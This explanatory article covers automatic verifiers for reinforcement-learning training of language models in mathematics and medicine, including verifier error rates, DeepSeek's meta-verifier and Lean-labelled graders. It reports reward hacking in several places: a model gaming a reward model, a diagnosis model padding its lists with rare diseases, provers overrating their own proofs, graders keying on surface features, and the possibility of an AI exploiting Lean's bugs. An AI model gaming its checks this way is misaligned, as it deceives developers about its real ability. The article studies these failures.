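# Automatic verifiers for fields without formal correctness checks, and whether AI can learn in them by trial and error

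## How trial-and-error training works and what makes a task checkable

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models by trial and error. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, attempts a task many times. A verifier automatically scores each attempt, and training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The verifier can be a program, a set of tests, a second trained model or a record of how things turned out. The score is called the reward, and the model producing the attempts is called the policy.

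The method took hold in mathematics and programming because computers can run formal checks, which apply fixed rules, in those fields. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from what came before. A test suite runs a program and compares its outputs with known correct ones. Nobody has a comparable check for a diagnosis, a legal brief or a business plan, and Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" in *What is RLVR?*, a reference book on the method. How far trial-and-error training can go in such fields depends on what people can build to replace formal checks and how accurate the replacement has to be.

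### One step of training

A language model first learns to imitate a huge body of mostly human text by predicting the next word. Trial-and-error training comes afterwards and gives the model problems without sample solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach popular with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the model's training in detail. In each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. For a mathematics question, it had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the answer key. For a programming question, a compiler ran the model's code on a set of test cases. A separate reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning inside the required markers. The scoring did not assess the quality of the reasoning. In 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024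 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The scores alone do not settle how to change the model. The algorithm that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The result of that comparison is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

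Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question, and two pass (reward 1) while six fail (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This gives 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, for a passing attempt and −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58, for a failing one. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, and get +1.62 and −0.54.) The update raises the probability of the two passing answers and lowers the probability of the six failing ones, in proportion to these advantages. To keep the update small, training caps how much any one answer can contribute once its probability has shifted, and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of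 itself.

Under this formula, a success counts for more when it is rare. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. The update applies the same advantage to every part of an answer, so if a passing answer contains a blunder and then recovers from it, the update reinforces the blunder too. The steps that help are favoured only on average, over many attempts.

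The most important consequence is that the model learns nothing from a question when all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% for a question it solves half the time and 92% for one it solves once in a hundred tries. Such groups are common in practice. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight tries at each of 37,970 mathematics problems, and it scored either zero or eight on 51.4% of them. Koyluoglu then chose training problems using a running estimate of which ones would produce mixed results. Training on randomly chosen problems had raised accuracy from 37.5% to 41.6% at best, and training on the selected ones raised it to 42.9%. Selection cannot help with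 a problem the model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce.

By the same arithmetic, a lenient grader that gives every answer full marks produces no learning, however much the answers differ in quality. A grader with finer marks avoids this problem but creates another, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the scale of the differences. If a grader gives two essays 0.71 and six essays 0.70, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, exactly as if two had passed and six had failed. If that 0.01 difference is just random noise in the grading, the model still receives a full-sized update in a meaningless direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a variant of the algorithm that leaves out the division.

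Grading has to be automatic because training requires so many grades. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run needed about 5.3 million, at 512 answers per step. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need more than 200 years of full-time work. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that with human graders, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to read, and harder tasks need graders who are harder to find. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power.

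### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this dependence on grading into a general claim. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

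- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the score tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Graded reward: the check can rank solutions from worse to better, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Wei's explanation is that a task with these properties allows many updates, each carrying a lot of information. The essay's historical evidence is weaker. Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The word "proportional" is best read loosely, because nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability.

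The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has a shorter list of conditions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted in November 2025. They determine how far an AI can "practice" a task. The setting must be resettable, so that each attempt can start from the beginning, and efficient, so that the model can make many attempts. It must also be rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score any attempt. Efficiency roughly covers Wei's speed and scale. Resetting has no counterpart in Wei's list because it concerns the setting of the attempt more than the grading. A chess position can be reset at will, for example, but a negotiation with a real client can't. Karpathy's last condition is weaker than Wei's requirements, since an automated process can give inaccurate rewards.

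The table rates four tasks on Wei's five properties and Karpathy's condition about resetting. These ratings are rough judgements. The sudoku and diet tasks are Wei's examples.

| Property | Sudoku | Program with tests | Diet recommendation | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly: the tests stand in for what the user wants | Yes, in people's later health | Partly: competent lawyers disagree |
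| Speed | Instant | Seconds to minutes | Years | Minutes for a lawyer's opinion; years for a court ruling, if one ever comes |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | No: each diet needs its own trial | No, with human readers |
| Low noise | Yes | Depends on how thorough the tests are | No: people differ, and many abandon diets | No |
| Graded reward | Weak: a grid with one error may be far from solved | Share of tests passed | Yes: weight, blood pressure | Only as a matter of opinion |
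| Resettable | Yes | Usually | No | A draft, yes; a signed contract, no |

The diet and the contract clause both score badly, for different reasons. A diet has a true effect on health, but measuring it takes too long and costs too much to be useful for training. A verifier for diets would need an early sign that reliably predicts the later outcome. Waiting does not help much with the contract clause, since most clauses never come before a judge. Lawyers may also disagree about what a good clause looks like, so someone has to decide that before a verifier can measure it.

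Where graded reward is available, it lets a model learn even when every attempt in a group fails, since eight failed attempts can still earn different scores. But partial credit can mislead, because a program that passes seven tests out of ten may be nearly right or may rest on an idea that can never work. In Koyluoglu's programming experiment, a program earned its reward only by passing every test.

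### Making and checking

Trial-and-error training relies on solutions being easier to check than to produce. Wei gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any visitor can quickly tell whether it works. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following another person's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Some solutions are harder to check than to produce. An essay full of false statements may take longer to fact-check than to write. Anyone can propose the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli" in five seconds, but researchers would need years to find out whether it benefits people.

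People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. A hard competition problem is trivial to grade with an answer key. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but a good test suite can check it in seconds. Someone still has to prepare the key or the tests, but they can then be reused for millions of attempts. Wei notes that a list of famous players would speed up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but some correct answers may be missing from the list.

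An answer key also requires someone to know the answer, so open problems can't have one, but some of them can be checked without it. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the best ones, works on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, even if nobody knows the best one.

Toner distinguishes tasks that are easy to check from tasks that have a right answer. Whether a certain chain of reactions will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A computer can immediately check whether a poem satisfies a list of formal constraints, even though there is no single right poem. Toner argues that the poem is much better suited to this kind of training. The check is still incomplete, since a poem can meet every constraint and be bad. Developers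 already train on tasks of this sort, for instance by rewarding answers that are a required length or avoid certain words, and the model learns to obey the constraint.

Computer science has a formal version of the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. As of late November 2026, no one had settled whether the two classes are the same, but most computer scientists believed they differ, which would mean some problems are far harder to solve than to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*).

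The essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* cautions against concluding from NP that checking is generally easier than solving, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop. The essay adds that everyday experience may be biased in the same way, because people tend to delegate tasks whose results they can judge.

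A commenter on the essay accepts the example but disputes its relevance, because a person who delegates work does not have to rule on every possible submission. If they ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile. They can also send back a program that is supposed to stop if they can't understand it. The checker may also demand evidence along with the work, and another commenter's example shows why this helps. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the maker also hands over the two primes, a computer can confirm the claim almost immediately.

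The essay's defender answered that sending back unclear cases does not help against an adversary, who looks for work that seems clear but is wrong. On this view, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. The other side replied that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, because a person who claims to have found a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. A third participant objected that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left.

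That last objection matters most for training. A verifier can in effect return unclear work by rejecting whatever it cannot confirm, though some good work will then fail. But it must also judge attempts in which nobody has pointed out a flaw. Training also puts the verifier under something like adversarial pressure, even if the model has no intention to deceive, because each update makes the model more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepted.

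### Wrong grades and repeated rounds

A false positive is a bad attempt that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a good attempt that it rejects. If the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a checker that compares the two character by character produces a false negative. A faulty program that passes because the tests never run the faulty part is a false positive. Which attempts count as good depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct final answer based on flawed reasoning is a success if the aim is correct answers, but a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning.

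Some false positives occur at random, and the model cannot learn to cause them. Others depend on a feature of the answer, such as a phrase or a format. These errors are exploitable if the model produces the feature often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Exploitable errors lead to reward hacking, in which the reward goes up without any improvement at the task. DeepSeek-AI saw this with a reward model, a second neural network that scored answers for helpfulness. The reward kept rising during training while the model being trained got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. DeepSeek had already decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks and used fixed rules instead. It had no such rules for general requests, so it used preference-based rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

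That restriction is a problem for fields without formal checks, where the obvious replacement is an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Its main advantage, as Toner says, is that it can evaluate almost anything, but there is no guarantee that its grades reflect what the developer cares about. A judge doesn't have to be able to do the work itself. Toner, who claims no talent for design, can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one. But a judge must be able to tell good work from bad, which becomes harder as the work improves.

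*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each of 15 models served as both a writer of answers and a judge, and the judges were not shown the known correct answers. Judges recognised correct answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. The writer's strength mattered mainly when an answer was wrong, and judges caught errors less often when the writer was stronger. In one comparison, using a judge to filter the answers of a smaller and a larger model from the same family shrank the accuracy gap between them by 75.7%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may differ for current models.

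Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. If this judge also accepted 90% of correct answers, it would accept 83% of the strong model's wrong answers and 90% of its correct ones. In most groups, the scores would barely distinguish good answers from bad, so the advantages calculated from them would be almost entirely noise.

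This matters most in a recursive loop, which here means repeated training in which the improved model, or a grader improved alongside it, supplies the grades or tasks for the next round. Such a loop would allow progress without waiting for people to write answer keys. But false positives from one round can become part of the material for the next. A model that has learned to write persuasive but wrong arguments may reward them when it acts as the grader. Even a grader that never changes becomes less reliable, because the model's remaining mistakes are increasingly the ones the grader misses. The loop will keep producing real improvement only if the verifier stays reliable on the work of a model better than the one it was built to check.

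A proof checker comes close to meeting that demand, because its rules are the same no matter who wrote the proof or how clever they were. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, far too long for a person to check by hand. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. Even Lean has had bugs that allowed a proof of 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit its remaining weaknesses until someone fixes them. Lean also certifies only the formal statement it receives, so a person still has to check that the statement matches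 the intended problem.

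## Mathematical proofs in ordinary language: training a grader of arguments

People and language models usually write proofs in prose, which a proof checker such as Lean can't process. Someone has to translate the prose into a formal language first, and *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) points out that formal languages demand far more detail than people normally write. If the translator silently repairs a gap, Lean accepts an argument that the original author never made.

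An answer key avoids the translation but doesn't check the reasoning. A student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes has the right answer and an invalid method. Language models make subtler mistakes of this kind. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists circular arguments, tests of a few small cases in place of a proof, and plausible theorems that do not exist. Many problems also have no final answer to compare. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the conclusion is given, so a grader can only assess the argument.

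A verifier for prose proofs therefore has to judge reasoning, as a verifier in law or medicine would. In mathematics, unlike in those fields, experts can usually establish whether the verifier was right.

### Grading the proof, then grading the criticism

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek built a verifier of this kind. They collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A language model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound argument with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

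DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to reproduce these scores. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no model solution beside them. It writes an analysis of any faults and ends with a score of its own, for which it receives this reward:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

If the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gives it 0.5, the reward is 0.5. This is multiplied by a format reward, which is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The experts' scores act as an answer key, which makes grading a task with checkable answers.

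This reward does not depend on whether the criticism is correct. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the experts gave it 0 for that reason. A verifier receives full reward if it also gives 0, even if it misses the division and objects to a correct step instead. Such invented faults matter because the prover, the model that writes proofs, later uses the criticism to revise its work.

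DeepSeek's remedy was a meta-verifier, a model that grades the verifier's criticism. Experts first scored a set of the verifier's analyses according to whether the faults existed and whether they justified the score. DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to reproduce those scores, and then trained the verifier further with a new reward:

reward = format reward × score reward × meta-score

Because the three factors are multiplied, a verifier that invents a fault and gets a meta-score of 0 earns no reward, even if its score for the proof is correct. The design relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, since the meta-verifier only has to check the step the verifier criticised.

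The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, part of the rise may come from the verifier adapting to the meta-verifier's errors.

### Training the prover

The simplest way to train the prover is to use the verifier's score as its reward. Shao and colleagues found a weakness when they also asked the prover to assess its own work. It tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had the prover write a proof followed by a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

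reward = format reward × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward)

The self-assessment reward is again a product, here of how closely the prover's score for its own proof matches the verifier's score and the quality of the self-criticism. If the format is right and the self-criticism gets full marks for quality, the prover always earns more by admitting a fault than by hiding it, and it earns the most by fixing the fault. A correct proof that the prover rates as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover admits that it is worthless and 0 if the prover rates it as perfect. A proof with minor errors earns 0.62 if the prover assesses it accurately and 0.50 if the prover gives it a score of 1.

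The second term also gives the model something to learn from when every proof in a group fails, because some self-assessments are more accurate than others. In that case, the model learns to recognise a failed proof but not how to find a correct one.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the mathematicians needed more time to label new proofs. DeepSeek replaced them in stages with extra computation:

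1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the fault counts as real if most of them confirm it.
3. Among the analyses that gave the lowest score, if enough hold up, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to human experts or are thrown out.

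In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the labels, and quality checks found that they agreed well with expert judgement. The procedure uses computing power to produce training data for a better verifier, which is then used to train a better prover, and the cycle repeats. Its weak point is the label of 1, which marks a proof as correct. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model cannot recognise the flaw, every analysis will miss it, and the next verifier will learn that the flawed proof is correct.

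### Competition results

For hard problems, Shao and colleagues combined the trained model with a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then used the analyses to revise the best proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model reached gold-medal level on the 2024 Chinese olympiad and on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, where it solved five of the six problems. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

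These human grades are much better evidence than the same paper's comparison on DeepSeek's in-house set of 91 problems. DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro there, but DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to get high scores from that verifier. AI grades can be too high even without this bias. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model that uses DeepSeek's search procedure, compares ways of scoring DeepSeekMath-V2 on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. Averaging the AI-given scores produced 73.8, which is 11.9 points above the human rating, while a different scoring rule produced 57.7, which is 4.2 points below it.

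Later systems have kept the main parts of the design. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an NVIDIA team built from three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model and officially entered in the 2026 IMO. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, without a proof checker or other tools. The team trained one version with largely the same reward as DeepSeek's, but without the self-assessment part. They used only problems that the starting model solved in one to three of four attempts, so that most groups would contain both successes and failures. On 30 development problems worth 210 points, the search scored 162 with the original model and 180 with the version trained by reinforcement learning. A jury of three models from other companies gave these scores, so the trained version probably learned more than how to score well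 with the grader used in training. Moshkov and colleagues also mention Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think and applies the same cycle of writing, checking and revising to research-level mathematics.

### What trained graders miss

During the competition, NVIDIA's system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 gradings. Moshkov and colleagues later tested this rule and several others on 300 difficult proofs. The jury of outside models again decided which proofs were correct.

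| Graders | Full marks needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on worked examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
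| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strictest rules reject about four in five correct proofs. That is tolerable in a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, while accepting a wrong proof ends the search. As a training reward, the same rules would give most correct proofs no credit.

More votes do not remove errors that the graders share. The IMO rule accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave full marks to 23 of them. Of the other two, one had a trivial defect and the other was worthless, because it rested on a false claim about symmetry and an explicit counterexample refuted its conclusion. All three versions of the model had given the worthless proof full marks in all eight of their gradings. At the IMO itself, both the system's own graders and the outside jury put the total at about 32 points, while the human graders gave 30. The whole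 difference came from the two hardest problems. Moshkov and colleagues suspect a blind spot that model graders share, which would make a jury of other models a weaker safeguard than it looks.

Graders can also learn to judge proofs by surface features. Mahdavi and colleagues examined a public collection of AI-written proofs that people had marked as correct or incorrect. They wrote a crude rule that labels a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle", correct if the text contains a row of three dashes, and incorrect otherwise. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with dashes. A grader trained on such data could learn to reward dashes, and a prover trained against that grader would soon learn to add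 them.

In the same study, Mahdavi and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs and found signs of a similar problem. After training, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on a separate set of competition proofs. They also tested the grader on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. The share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, and the grader accepted 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%. Some of the added rejections may be correct, since a right answer can rest on a bad argument. But the researchers suspect that the grader had mostly learned to spot poor style, such as missing justifications, and had not become better at following the mathematics.

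### Labels from Lean

A grader's training labels can come from a formal proof checker instead of from people or other graders. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to label prose proofs once, in advance, and then trained a verifier that never receives any Lean.

The researchers took about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements and asked one of Anthropic's Claude models to prove each, writing every step both as a sentence of ordinary mathematics and as a line of Lean. The model got one attempt and no feedback, because with Lean's error messages it would have repaired the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect. Lean then checked the formal lines. The researchers labeled the prose steps before the first failure "correct", and the failing step and everything after it "incorrect". In one example, the fifth of six steps asserts without justification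 that an operation leaves an element unchanged, so the first four steps were labeled correct and the last two incorrect.

A formal line can fail even when the mathematics in the sentence is sound, for instance because the model misused a Lean command. The researchers therefore used a second language model call to classify each failure, and kept only those it attributed to the mathematics. This produced 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them incorrect, and 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

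The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to label the steps of prose proofs. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to shorter mathematics problems. The table gives the results on five benchmarks and the best score among four commercial models that had no special training for the task. Each benchmark has its own measure, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

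| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

Lean's labels beat the human ones on four of the five benchmarks. The exception, ProcessBench, consists of short solutions like those in PRM800K. It also counts a missing justification as an error only if the gap makes the solution invalid, whereas the Lean labels count any unjustified step as an error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference explains most of the result but have not tested this.

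The researchers also trained the same small model to solve problems, rewarding correct final answers. Its accuracy at solving problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it became no better at finding errors in proofs, which suggests that grading may need its own training.

The practical gain is smaller than the benchmark scores suggest. When the verifier had to pick one proof out of 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for random choice. The labels are also inexact, even though they come from Lean, because a language model decides which failures are mathematical. In an audit, another model reread 60 failing steps from the two most common kinds of mathematical error and judged 26 to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues add that LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, and that Claude made all the errors, which may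 cover too narrow a range. They did not train on the same proofs with labels from an AI judge, so some of the advantage over PRM800K may come from training on proofs rather than from using Lean.

### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model also reached gold level at the IMO, writing its proofs in prose and scoring 35 out of 42 points. OpenAI has described its method less specifically than the press has.

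In an interview soon afterwards, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three of the researchers said they had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and had been encouraged by progress on "hard-to-verify tasks". They had chosen prose over Lean because informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than formalization does. They did not explain how the model's attempts were graded in training. Three former IMO medallists graded each final proof and agreed unanimously on whether it was correct.

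The name "universal verifier" comes from press reports in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, based on The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, described a system that automatically rates a model's answers, even in creative writing. According to the article, OpenAI increasingly relied on this system and had used it for the IMO model. Press accounts also described it as a language model that consults various sources while checking another model's answers. That would make it an AI judge with better resources than the model it grades, which is a familiar idea. Its value would depend on its error rates, which nobody outside the company has seen.

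Later statements by OpenAI staff confirm part of this, that the company has a general method for grading complex answers. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, a member of the IMO team, said that the project had contributed a way "to grade outputs that aren't single answers". She said that OpenAI was applying the work beyond mathematics and hoped to build it into future models, but that it was not in GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, another researcher, Jerry Tworek, promised the public a much better version of the IMO model and said it would fix "just some" of the limitations of current language models. In these articles, neither researcher said that the grading method works on creative writing, or how accurate it is.

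OpenAI had published a related experiment on primary-school mathematics in 2024. A prover model learned to write solutions, some deliberately misleading, while a verifier model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that a model trained only to be correct wrote accurate solutions that were hard to follow, and that people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as judging solutions from the new method. An automatic grader can therefore make human checking harder or easier, depending on what else the training rewards.

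### What other fields lack

Proofs are harder to verify than numerical answers and take experts a long time to grade, but the experts mostly end up agreeing. Alex Wei of OpenAI's IMO team told Scientific American that this agreement makes mathematics a good proving ground, and that readers of poetry would disagree more. Still, mathematicians don't always agree. In the collection that Mahdavi and colleagues studied, the human graders were right an estimated 90% of the time, and one AI grader already matched their labels 88% of the time. With labels this unreliable, researchers can no longer use them to tell whether a new grader is an improvement. In fields where experts disagree more often, this problem will arise with weaker graders.

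A proof also contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it, and a single invalid step makes it invalid. DeepSeek's method relies on both facts. The meta-verifier can confirm a fault by rereading the step, and the labelling procedure can safely take the lowest justified score. A business plan, by contrast, may fail because of a competitor it never mentions, and rereading the plan won't reveal that. Even a good plan has real weaknesses that its strengths outweigh. A critic can find something wrong with almost any essay or treatment plan, so taking the lowest justified score would mark down nearly all of them.

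The third advantage of mathematics is that it has a formal tool, Lean, to fall back on. Other fields have partial equivalents. Guo and colleagues cite attempts to put tax, legal and medical reasoning into a form that computers can check, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that test suites and scientific simulators could label parts of arguments as Lean does. Such tools would leave other parts unchecked. For example, a program can check that a tax bill follows from the figures and the rates, but not that an expense was "reasonable".

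Even a partial tool can reveal errors that AI judges share. In the LeanPRM experiments, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 benchmark proofs. Some of these cases depend on Lean's strict conventions, but one is a proof that stops before reaching its conclusion, and all four models accepted every step. In a field without a formal tool, their agreement would have looked like good evidence that the proof was complete.

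## Medicine: grading advice by physicians' checklists

Medicine's closest equivalent to a formal check is the patient's later outcome, which is a poor training signal. A patient who is prescribed a blood pressure drug and has no stroke in the next ten years might not have had one without the drug either. The outcome also depends on whether the patient takes the pills, on their other illnesses and on luck. Nobody can observe what a different treatment would have done for the same person. Clinical trials address this by comparing groups of patients, but a trial needs months or years to compare a few treatments, while a single training step may compare 16 answers to one question.

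A model that learns from its failures also can't practise on patients. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical AI agents, describes simulators as the place where an agent can practise before it works with patients. But a simulator has to invent whatever the medical records lack. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to list possible diseases and request further tests on 959 pathology cases. Only 287 of the cases came with real test results, and the model could ask for tests that nobody had run. When a result was missing, a language model that knew the true diagnosis wrote a plausible one, using a table that links 1,629 diseases to 465 tissue markers. The invented results are probably more typical of each disease than a real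 patient's would be.

Expert opinion is the obvious substitute for outcomes, but experts often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) collects some measurements of this disagreement. Pathologists reached 75.3% agreement on breast biopsies, but only 48% on the borderline cases known as atypia. When pathologists saw the same atypia slide twice, they repeated their diagnosis 53% of the time. Disagreement in radiology has stayed at about 30–40%. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement on major depression was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

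### The parts with a right answer

Exam questions are the easiest part of medicine to check because they have an answer key. In September 2026, a model from OpenEvidence got the first perfect score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (reported by Bruce, 2026, in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). These questions have little training value left for a model at that level, since it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass.

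A diagnosis can also be confirmed, for instance by a biopsy. According to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026), a Microsoft system that works through cases step by step was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Hua and colleagues used confirmed diagnoses as a training reward. Their model ranks possible diseases, and the reward depends on where the true one appears in the list. With the setting they used for a first consultation, a list of three earns 0.73 if the true disease is first, 0.21 if it is second and 0.06 if it is third. A list containing only the true disease earns 1.

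Even this check needs an AI judge, because the same disease can go by several names. The model learned to exploit the check by adding rare diseases to every list. Under the reward formula, a fourth disease lowers the reward by only about 0.01 when the first guess is right, and raises it by about 0.02 when the fourth is right. The model also gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. In response, the researchers penalized contradictions and factual errors, and had the judge compare each diagnosis with closely related but wrong ones from the original case report. A diagnosis that matched most of the wrong ones counted as too vague.

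Findings in a radiology report lie somewhere in between. A program can check whether a report mentions the same fracture as a reference report, but the reference is usually another radiologist's reading, and radiologists can disagree.

Much of a physician's skill can't be checked against an answer key. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* names three such abilities: noticing when a question leaves out something important, being clear about what is uncertain, and advising people when they need medical attention. If a parent writes that their baby has a fever, the best reply may be to ask how old the baby is. Nothing that happens later will prove that this was the right question, so someone has to decide in advance what a good reply contains.

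### HealthBench

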